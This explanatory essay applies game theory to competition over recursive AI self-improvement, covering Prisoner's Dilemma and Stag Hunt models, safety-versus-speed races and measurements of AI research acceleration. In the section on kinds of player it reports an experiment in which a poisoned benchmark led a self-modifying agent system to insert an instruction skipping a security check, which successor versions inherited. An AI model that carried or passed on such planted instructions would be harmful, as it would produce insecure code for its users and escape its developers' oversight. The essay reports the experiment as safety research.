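# Why competition between self-improving AI systems can be unstable: a game-theoretic account

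## Self-improving AI and the game theory needed to discuss it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with people doing less and less of the work. For decades it was a thought experiment. Several companies now pursue it because a developer that lets AI speed up its research may pull ahead of its rivals. Some of their leaders also worry about it, because that developer may produce systems that no one understands or controls. How far each developer should go depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can explain how rivals fail to be cautious even when they would all gain from caution.

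### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Discussions of self-improving AI usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Once the first such machine existed, further improvements would no longer depend on human researchers.

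Plenty of people are still involved in real AI research, which makes recursive self-improvement (RSI) awkward to define. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead, and soon found that it needed a clearer definition. If the term covers research in which people still carry out some of the steps and AI speeds up the whole process, RSI seems to be here already. A stricter definition would require AI to do everything except buy the hardware and approve the next step. Conitzer doubts that human approval would mean much by then, and compares it to the decision of a judge who tends to defer to an unexplained "high-risk" label on a defendant.

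Developers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in both a broad and a narrow sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defined it broadly as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". In its statistics, Anthropic treats RSI as a future point at which AI develops its successor with no human help.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical definition of RSI. An ordinary learning system turns experience *E* into a way of behaving *h*, using a built-in bias *B* to choose between rules that fit the data equally well. In symbols, *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*), where *A* is the learning algorithm. RSI begins when the system improves *B* by itself and also revises the procedure by which it improves *B*. This definition doesn't depend on how many people are involved,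 so a person may still approve each change.

The most important distinction for how rivals behave is between partial automation of AI research, which exists, and a closed loop without people, which does not. Conitzer tested the difference on a small scale by asking a commercial AI model to train a language model from scratch. The AI did so from a single prompt and improved the new model when asked, but the new model remained far weaker than the AI that trained it. Under partial automation, a company makes many small decisions about speed and can revise each of them. Starting a closed loop is more like pressing a button, although Conitzer calls the button a convenient abstraction and adds that people could make the decision clear-cut by agreeing on a red line.

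### How far automation has gone

The most thorough outside measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Well-specified tasks are those a computer can grade; messier work may have sped up less.

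The factor of two is a central guess with a wide margin. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. It seems fairly certain that Anthropic has sped up, but less certain by how much.

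METR tentatively attributes about 80% of this acceleration to AI. It ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this research compute accounts for much of the speedup. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and when Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

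Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also starts from the fact that labour is only one input, but reaches a more alarming number. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, reckons that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, software progress must be running two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, AI must have sped up researchers' labour by the square of that, four to nine times, and diminishing returns push the figure towards ten. Cotra acknowledges that each step is rough. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

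Another measure of progress is the share of AI research and development that AI performs, one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that "led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Anthropic sampled some 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff handled them, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. No category was fully automated. Because a Claude model graded Claude's usefulness, the evidence for the exact percentage is weak, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for moderate grading errors to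 explain.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured only how often its agents finish a task without help. In October 2026 they did so on 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

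These percentages measure different things, so they should not be added or compared, but they all indicate that AI systems cannot yet improve themselves without people. METR's report, which Chan and Huamani quote, found that AI could not yet do "highly significant and fully autonomous" work on the parts of training that matter most, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

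While METR was working in Anthropic's offices, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic meanwhile sped up, and it described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". One explanation is that the company does not mean what it says. Another is that it wants everyone to slow down but sees no point in doing so alone; Anthropic does state that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated. Whether the second explanation makes sense depends on who is choosing, what each of them wants and what each expects the others to do.

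### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result and who cares about it. In a penalty kick, the players are the kicker and the goalkeeper. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, including its risks. For example, a company that gains 5 from releasing a model but has a 10% chance of losing 30 in an accident has an expected payoff of 5 − 3 = 2. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If the ball will go left, the goalkeeper's best reply is to dive left.

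In an *equilibrium*, every player is making a best reply, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Two drivers approaching each other are in equilibrium if both keep right or if both keep left, so a game can have more than one equilibrium.

A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in the penalty kick. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the buyer and seller of a house both want a sale but disagree about the price.

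Suppose now that companies A and B each choose either to race, developing at full speed, or to pace, developing only as fast as safety work advances. They care only about their shares of a fixed market, and a company that races while its rival paces takes business worth 3 from the rival. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **A paces** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

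Racing is the best reply to either choice, so both companies race and receive the same payoffs they would have received from mutual pacing. Whatever the numbers, racing cannot leave both companies worse off than pacing while the game stays zero-sum. If the two payoffs always add up to the same total *c*, then B's payoff is *c* minus A's, so any outcome that is worse for A is better for B by the same amount.

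Let each company that races also create a danger with an expected cost of 1 to both of them.

| | B races | B paces |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −2, −2 | 2, −4 |
| **A paces** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Racing is still each company's best reply whatever the other does, since it yields 2 rather than 0 if the other paces and −2 rather than −4 if the other races. But mutual racing now leaves each company at −2, while mutual pacing would give each 0. This is a *poor equilibrium*, meaning one that every player likes less than some other possible outcome. The conflict over customers is the same as before, but mutual racing now hurts both companies because they share an interest in avoiding the danger. Other payoffs produce other mixed-motive games, including some in which pacing is the best reply to pacing.

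The players share this interest unless they care only about being ahead. If each company's payoff is its own number minus its rival's, the second table becomes zero-sum again. Mutual racing gives both 0, lone racing gives 6 and −6, and a disaster that strikes both equally lowers neither payoff. But suppose each company subtracts only a fraction *k* of its rival's number. Mutual racing then gives each −2(1 − *k*), which is below 0 for every *k* less than 1, and racing remains the best reply. Even a slight concern for absolute outcomes therefore brings back the poor equilibrium. Amodei's essay suggests that developers have this concern, as does OpenAI's remark that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Such statements are only mild evidence, because they are easy to make.

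### Three meanings of "instability"

People who call competition over AI unstable may have quite different troubles in mind, and a cure for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes they mean an outcome that is stable and bad for everyone. Mutual racing in the second table is an example. Neither company will stop racing on its own, and the racing eventually causes an accident or a loss of control that damages the world around them. Trust does not help, because each company would race even if it were certain that the other was pacing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races.

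They may instead mean restraint that a single deviation or doubt can undo. Two companies may each be content to pace themselves as long as the other does. A secret training run by either would end that restraint, and a rumour of one might too. Stability then depends heavily on what each company can find out about the other, which at present is not much. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If evaluators with months of access to internal data could not be more certain than that, a competitor without such access has ample room for suspicion.

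Instability can also mean that a bargain fails because power is shifting. Two sides may strike a deal that suits both today, but if one is growing stronger, it will want better terms later. The other side can foresee this and may prefer to act while it still can. This can happen even if neither side cheats and both are fully informed. The faster capabilities grow, the sooner the deal stops matching the balance of power.

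### Two kinds of player

The players so far have been companies, but states deciding how far to let AI improve itself can be treated as players too. Treating either as a single player is a simplification. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. A company's aims result from arguments among people like Coxon and their managers. Still, companies and states keep fairly steady aims from year to year, and they can be subject to laws, contracts and inspections.

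AI systems that choose their own modifications would be a different kind of player, but they remain hypothetical as long as people make the decisions that OpenAI lists. Game theory ordinarily takes a player's payoffs as given. A system that rewrites itself might change its payoffs after making a promise, and so might no longer have the same reasons to keep it. Researchers have deliberately produced a faintly similar effect. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second, working agent and its own improvement procedure. A poisoned benchmark led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Successor versions inherited the instruction and kept producing insecure code, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

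Unlike boards of directors, AI systems might also be able to copy themselves or read one another's code, which could make some kinds of agreement easier. We therefore can't infer much about self-modifying AI systems from a finding about companies, or the reverse, until someone has shown that the finding's assumptions hold for both.

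## When both sides lose by racing: Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

Once racing created a danger shared by companies A and B, each still did better by racing whatever the other did, although both preferred mutual pacing to mutual racing. Game theorists call this a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and many people assume that the real competition over AI has the same structure. At the October 2026 event where Conitzer's working group met, some participants described RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, while others argued that this was the wrong game.

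The usual alternative is the *Stag Hunt*, named after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunters should wait for the stag if they expect the others to wait, and otherwise chase rabbits. Both outcomes are equilibria, but everyone prefers the stag. In the AI version, each side does best by matching the other, whether the other is pacing or racing. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, who retell the story in Fortune (2026), think it fits AI because countries can gain more together than apart. Models of RSI also produce a Stag Hunt, but because of RSI's dangers.

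An agreement not to race needs penalties if the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt it only needs to make each player certain that the other won't race.

### Conitzer's two games

Conitzer imagines two players, such as companies or countries, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Starting it gives a player a benefit of 1 and gives the other player nothing, but it causes both players expected damage *r* each. In the first game the damage adds up, so if both start RSI, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*.

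| | B starts RSI | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts RSI** | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A refrains** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Starting RSI changes A's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever B does. The payoff goes from 0 to 1 − *r* if B refrains, and from −*r* to 1 − 2*r* if B starts too. When *r* is below 1, starting is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whichever choice the rival makes. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is worse than 0 when *r* exceeds 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Each player counts only the damage its process does to itself, although the process does the same damage to the other player.

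At *r* = 3/4, for example, a player who starts alone gains 1/4, but if both start, each loses 1/2. At *r* = 3/2, the process hurts its owner more than it helps, so neither player starts it. At *r* = 1/4, the game is known as *Deadlock*: both players start, and both end up better off than if neither had.

A Deadlock can turn into a dilemma as risk builds up. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers get 2 points each per round, and two safe ones get 1. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the accumulated risk. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once that risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%.

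In Conitzer's second game, two RSI processes are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if RSI either always ended in catastrophe or never did, no matter who started it, and nobody knew which.

| | B starts RSI | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts RSI** | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A refrains** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

If *r* is above 1, neither choice is dominant. A loses by starting if B refrains, but if B starts, A suffers the full damage either way and does better to start too and collect the benefit. At *r* = 3/2, mutual restraint gives both players 0, mutual RSI gives both −1/2, and a player who refrains alone gets −3/2. This is a Stag Hunt, and Conitzer thinks it resembles the common argument for starting RSI that someone else will do it anyway.

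Conitzer finds the stag hunt story a poor match for AI development, where the dangerous choice should not be the normal one, and offers a different story. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may have been built with extremely flammable materials. If it was, a single candle will burn it down, so a tenant living there alone would never light one. But if one tenant is already burning candles, the other is no safer for going without. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into the equilibrium where both light candles through habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles, which did no harm. Now the shops sell only big ones, and each tenant still expects the other to light them. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to push ahead because everyone always has.

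### Between the two extremes

Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between these two games but does not work out the intermediate cases. If a second RSI process adds *k* times *r* to the damage, each player loses (1 + *k*)*r* when both start. Setting *k* = 1 gives the first game, *k* = 0 gives the second, and values between 0 and 1 give the intermediate cases.

If the rival refrains, a player does better by starting when *r* is below 1, as before. If the rival starts, the player's own process adds only *kr* to the damage, so joining in is better when *r* is below 1/*k*. Both players are worse off under mutual RSI than under mutual restraint when *r* is above 1/(1 + *k*). The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for *r* between 1/(1 + *k*) and 1, and a Stag Hunt for *r* between 1 and 1/*k*. Refraining is dominant when *r* is above 1/*k*.

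The size of *k* depends on why AI might go wrong. Suppose each process has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that can happen only once. The second process then adds danger only in the 90% of cases where the first one goes well, so *k* is 0.9. The game is then a Stag Hunt only if *r* is between 1 and 1.11, and any player who thinks RSI is more dangerous than that should refrain whatever its rival does. But if both processes would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the only known method of controlling them, *k* is close to 0 and the range is much wider. The case for treating RSI as a Stag Hunt therefore depends heavily on rival projects sharing the same dangers.

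If two processes were more than twice as dangerous as one, *k* would exceed 1 and the game would change. At *k* = 2 and *r* = 3/4, each player's best reply is to start if the other shows restraint and to show restraint if the other starts. This is *Chicken*, in which each player hopes the other will give way.

### How much trust restraint needs

In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but restraint is risky. Suppose *k* is 0 and A believes that B will refrain with probability *q*. If A refrains, it loses nothing when B also refrains and loses *r* when B does not, so its expected payoff is −(1 − *q*)*r*. If A starts, it gets 1 − *r* either way. Refraining is at least as good when −(1 − *q*)*r* ≥ 1 − *r*, which simplifies to *q* ≥ 1/*r*.

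At *r* = 3/2, A will therefore refrain only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will too. If A puts that chance at 60%, its expected payoff is −0.6 from refraining and −0.5 from starting. So A starts RSI, even though it would prefer that neither side start and thinks B will probably refrain.

Game theorists can compare equilibria by asking which choice is safer for a player who doesn't know what the other player will do. In a game like this, with two identical players and two choices, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its choice is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. With *k* = 0, restraint is risk-dominant only if *r* is above 2. For *r* between 1 and 2, racing is the safer choice, even though mutual restraint is better for both players.

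The trust required falls as *k* rises, because joining a race then adds to the danger. The general condition is *q* ≥ (1 − *kr*)/((1 − *k*)*r*), and restraint is risk-dominant if *r* exceeds 2/(1 + *k*).

| Share of damage that a second process adds (*k*) | Prisoner's Dilemma if *r* is | Stag Hunt if *r* is | Trust needed at *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | above 1 | 67% |
| 1/4 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 56% |
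| 1/2 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | never | none |

In all these games, a greater shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite result for a race that is already under way.

### How likely a loss of control must be

The number *r* combines the probability of a disaster with its severity. A philosophy teacher separates the two in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026. Two sides, which may be states or companies, can each build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, or hold back. If the winner's AI obeys its makers, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *W*. With probability *p*, the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides lose *D* instead. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds,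 both get 0.

Suppose the other side is certain to hold back. Building then gives an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. Restraint is an equilibrium if this is no more than 0, which happens when

*p* ≥ *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If one side builds, the other always does better by building too, because the danger is the same either way and building gives it an even chance of winning. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it.

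The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence amounts to firing it, and a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if a disaster is as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The essayist considers a factor of nine conservative and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

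One reader disputed even a factor of nine, commenting that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make *W* enormous. The model's results also depend heavily on the essayist's assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster (*k* = 0). If the loser's AI could cause one too, restraint would become dominant at high levels of danger, as the essayist conceded to another reader.

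Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but near the threshold it still requires almost complete trust. In this model, restraint is worthwhile only if a side believes its rival will hold back with a probability of at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the danger at 10% must be certain that its rival will hold back. At 15% it needs to be 63% sure, and at 20%, 44% sure. Restraint becomes risk-dominant at about 18%, where the required probability falls to 50%. Leaders who put the danger at 10% may therefore be in a Stag Hunt and still race.

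The essayist also correctly points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, since nobody loses to a rival who holds back. But the trust needed for restraint does depend on it. With the danger still at 20% and *D* at nine times *W*, a side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure its rival will too, assuming losing costs as much as winning gains. If losing is as bad as the disaster itself, it must be at least 80% sure. Ash's fear of a rival who builds in secret therefore makes restraint far more fragile, though it doesn't turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

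### When the players are states

Unlike the players in these games, a country that comes second still gets something out of the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes this benefit in its model. In the model, two countries try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. One of them is certain to succeed, and arriving first is worth more than arriving second. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates at the expense of safety. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If one or both accelerate, each country bears an expected loss *c*.

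Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which gains it 30% of the 80-point difference, or 24 points. Which of the two games the countries are playing depends on whether *c* is smaller or larger than 24.

| A country's payoff if | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
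| it accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| it keeps to the baseline alone | 26 | −4 |

With *c* at 10, accelerating is the dominant strategy, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 60. With *c* at 40, each country does best by keeping to the baseline if its rival does too. The game is then a Stag Hunt, though Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game". In general, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*) times the difference in value between first and second place.

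As in the earlier games, each player weighs the gain from racing against a danger that a single racer already creates in full. The gain is 24 in this example, 1 in Conitzer's second game and (1 − *p*)*W* in the August essay. If the danger exceeds the gain, restraint is an equilibrium, and the trust it needs is the gain divided by the danger. With *c* at 40, that is 24/40, or 60%. The models differ when the danger is smaller than the gain. Conitzer's second game then has no dilemma, because one player's RSI takes nothing from the other except through the damage. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates also pushes its rival towards second place, which is enough by itself to create a Prisoner's Dilemma.

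Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards.

Real rivals are seldom equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads the other, to find when a moratorium on ASI would be in the interest of each. A safe win has value 1, and a loss of control does harm *C* to both states. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but gives up speed.

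Suppose two states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. In the more predictable of the two settings that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Below that value, mutual racing is the only equilibrium, which they call Preemption. For *C* between 1.6 and about 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, which they call Safe Harmony.

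A fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and let *C* be 2. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the danger. If the laggard races, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. Salib (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, arguing that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

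These cut-offs depend strongly on how much speed helps. If the outcome is less predictable, so that a state racing against a pausing rival of equal strength wins only 68% of the time, the cut-offs fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Pausing in this model resembles a slow and perfectly careful race, because even if both states pause, one of them still wins, without any danger. By contrast, a moratorium under which nobody builds ASI would leave no winner, and one that left some risk in place would be less safe.

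Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. This is decent evidence that concern has grown, but we can't infer from it whether the few people who would decide on a moratorium think disaster is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, or ten times as bad.

### Is the temptation to break out too strong?

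The best-known argument against such agreements is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also realise that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. This would make "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence in defiance of the treaty, too tempting in a tight race. He prefers that democracies build a healthy lead, so that they could later give up part of it to work on safety.

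In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer this argument while accepting its premises that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But an AI that could overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. A rival who foresaw such an advantage might go to war to prevent it. And the few people in control of the AI could use it against their own country's democratic institutions. An advantage large enough to justify the race therefore brings equally large dangers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a *trust dilemma*, another name for the Stag Hunt.

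They make a good case that if *W* is very large, *D* must be large too. Their argument gives less support for any particular value of *p*, and they expressly take no position on how likely a loss of control is. If *p* is low enough, racing remains tempting even when *D* is huge. The danger to democracy may also fail to deter leaders from racing, because the leaders who make that decision might be the ones who gain the power.

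Katzke and Futerman illustrate their dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their table swaps the last two, which would make cooperation dominant and contradict their text.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it believes the probability *q* that its rival will cooperate is at least one in nine, because the expected payoff from cooperating, 10*q*, is then at least the expected payoff from defecting, 2*q* + (1 − *q*). They infer that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

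The same paper also describes a United States on the brink of building ASI, with a 90% chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% one. It would have to be 90% sure that China would also hold back before doing so itself. The results differ so sharply from those in the table because mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome in the table, while a safe victory is just as good in the American example. Aschenbrenner's view of victory is closer to the one in the American example.

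Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful about inspections, because an ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that this would change if better algorithms made such projects much smaller. This is a serious qualification for RSI, because a company can automate its research inside data centres it already runs. METR needed access to internal records to measure how far Anthropic had gone in doing so.

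### Disagreements about payoffs and about beliefs

Some of these disputes are about payoffs, including how dangerous each player thinks AI is, and others are about players' beliefs about what their rivals will do. Aschenbrenner's argument that treaties are unstable includes both: "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)". The incentive to break out while a rival keeps its word depends on payoffs, and it disappears if the danger is great enough. The fear can persist even when neither side has the incentive, but better information about the rival can reduce it.

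Ash and the August essayist disagree about payoffs, because their conclusions depend on how much worse disaster is than victory is good. Researchers who study the same two states also disagree about payoffs, and they start from opposite games. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Evidence about the danger could settle this disagreement, but no amount of inspection would. Salib's point about second place also concerns payoffs, as does his remedy, a threat by the United States that would make refusing a mutual deal worse for China.

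Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could create this confidence even if the two governments are not friendly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show why this confidence matters. In their model, two firms may both prefer to stop if the other stops, but if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. Repeated play and monitoring can help, but not always.

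Public statements by AI companies' leaders don't settle which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh quote two of them from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Amodei said he would prefer a pause by everyone, but players prefer this in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support pausing if every rival were certain to do the same. This points towards a Stag Hunt, but it is a cautious answer to a hypothetical question.

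The hardest cases arise when a player is unsure about its rival's payoffs. Suppose A and B both privately put *r* at 3/2 in Conitzer's second game, so each will refrain only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B considers RSI fairly safe and will start it regardless. Even if a worried B would certainly refrain, A can be only 60% sure that B will, so A starts. B has the same doubts about A and starts too. Both would have refrained if each had known how worried the other was. B could tell A that it is worried, but it might say the same thing if it meant to race and wanted to slow A down.

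## Developers who give up safety for speed

The games so far gave each side two choices, to race or to hold back. A developer already in the race must also decide how cautious to be, for example how many weeks to spend testing a model before using it to build the next one. Every extra week makes an accident less likely but gives rivals time to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this choice, and later researchers have extended the model.

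### How much safety a lead can pay for

In the model, several teams, which may be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers do no harm because they never finish.

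A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards that rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, and winning at that level is worth almost *s* − *L*. So overtaking pays if

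*s* − *L* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most *L*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 from losing but almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

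The leader wins whether or not the developers cut safety, but cutting it leaves both worse off. At *e* = 0.5, the leader receives 0.4 and the follower 0.2, whereas they would have received 1 and 0.5 if both had been completely safe. The follower's readiness to overtake is enough to produce this equilibrium.

At *e* = 1 the follower gets 0 in both cases, so a team that knows it is behind gains nothing from a safety agreement, though it would have gained from one signed earlier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates the expected payoff for each of *n* teams before anyone knows who leads. This payoff is the winner's expected safety multiplied by 1 − *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For two teams with *e* = 1, each team's payoff is half the expected safety, so both would benefit from raising safety.

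People seem to behave much as the model's follower does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs illustrated a Deadlock in the previous section, found that falling behind led human participants to choose unsafe development. The experiment was designed so that safe development was slower, so it is evidence about how people respond to that trade-off, not about whether AI developers face it.

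### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also studied teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The second case can arise because a company might know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard it is to build powerful AI.

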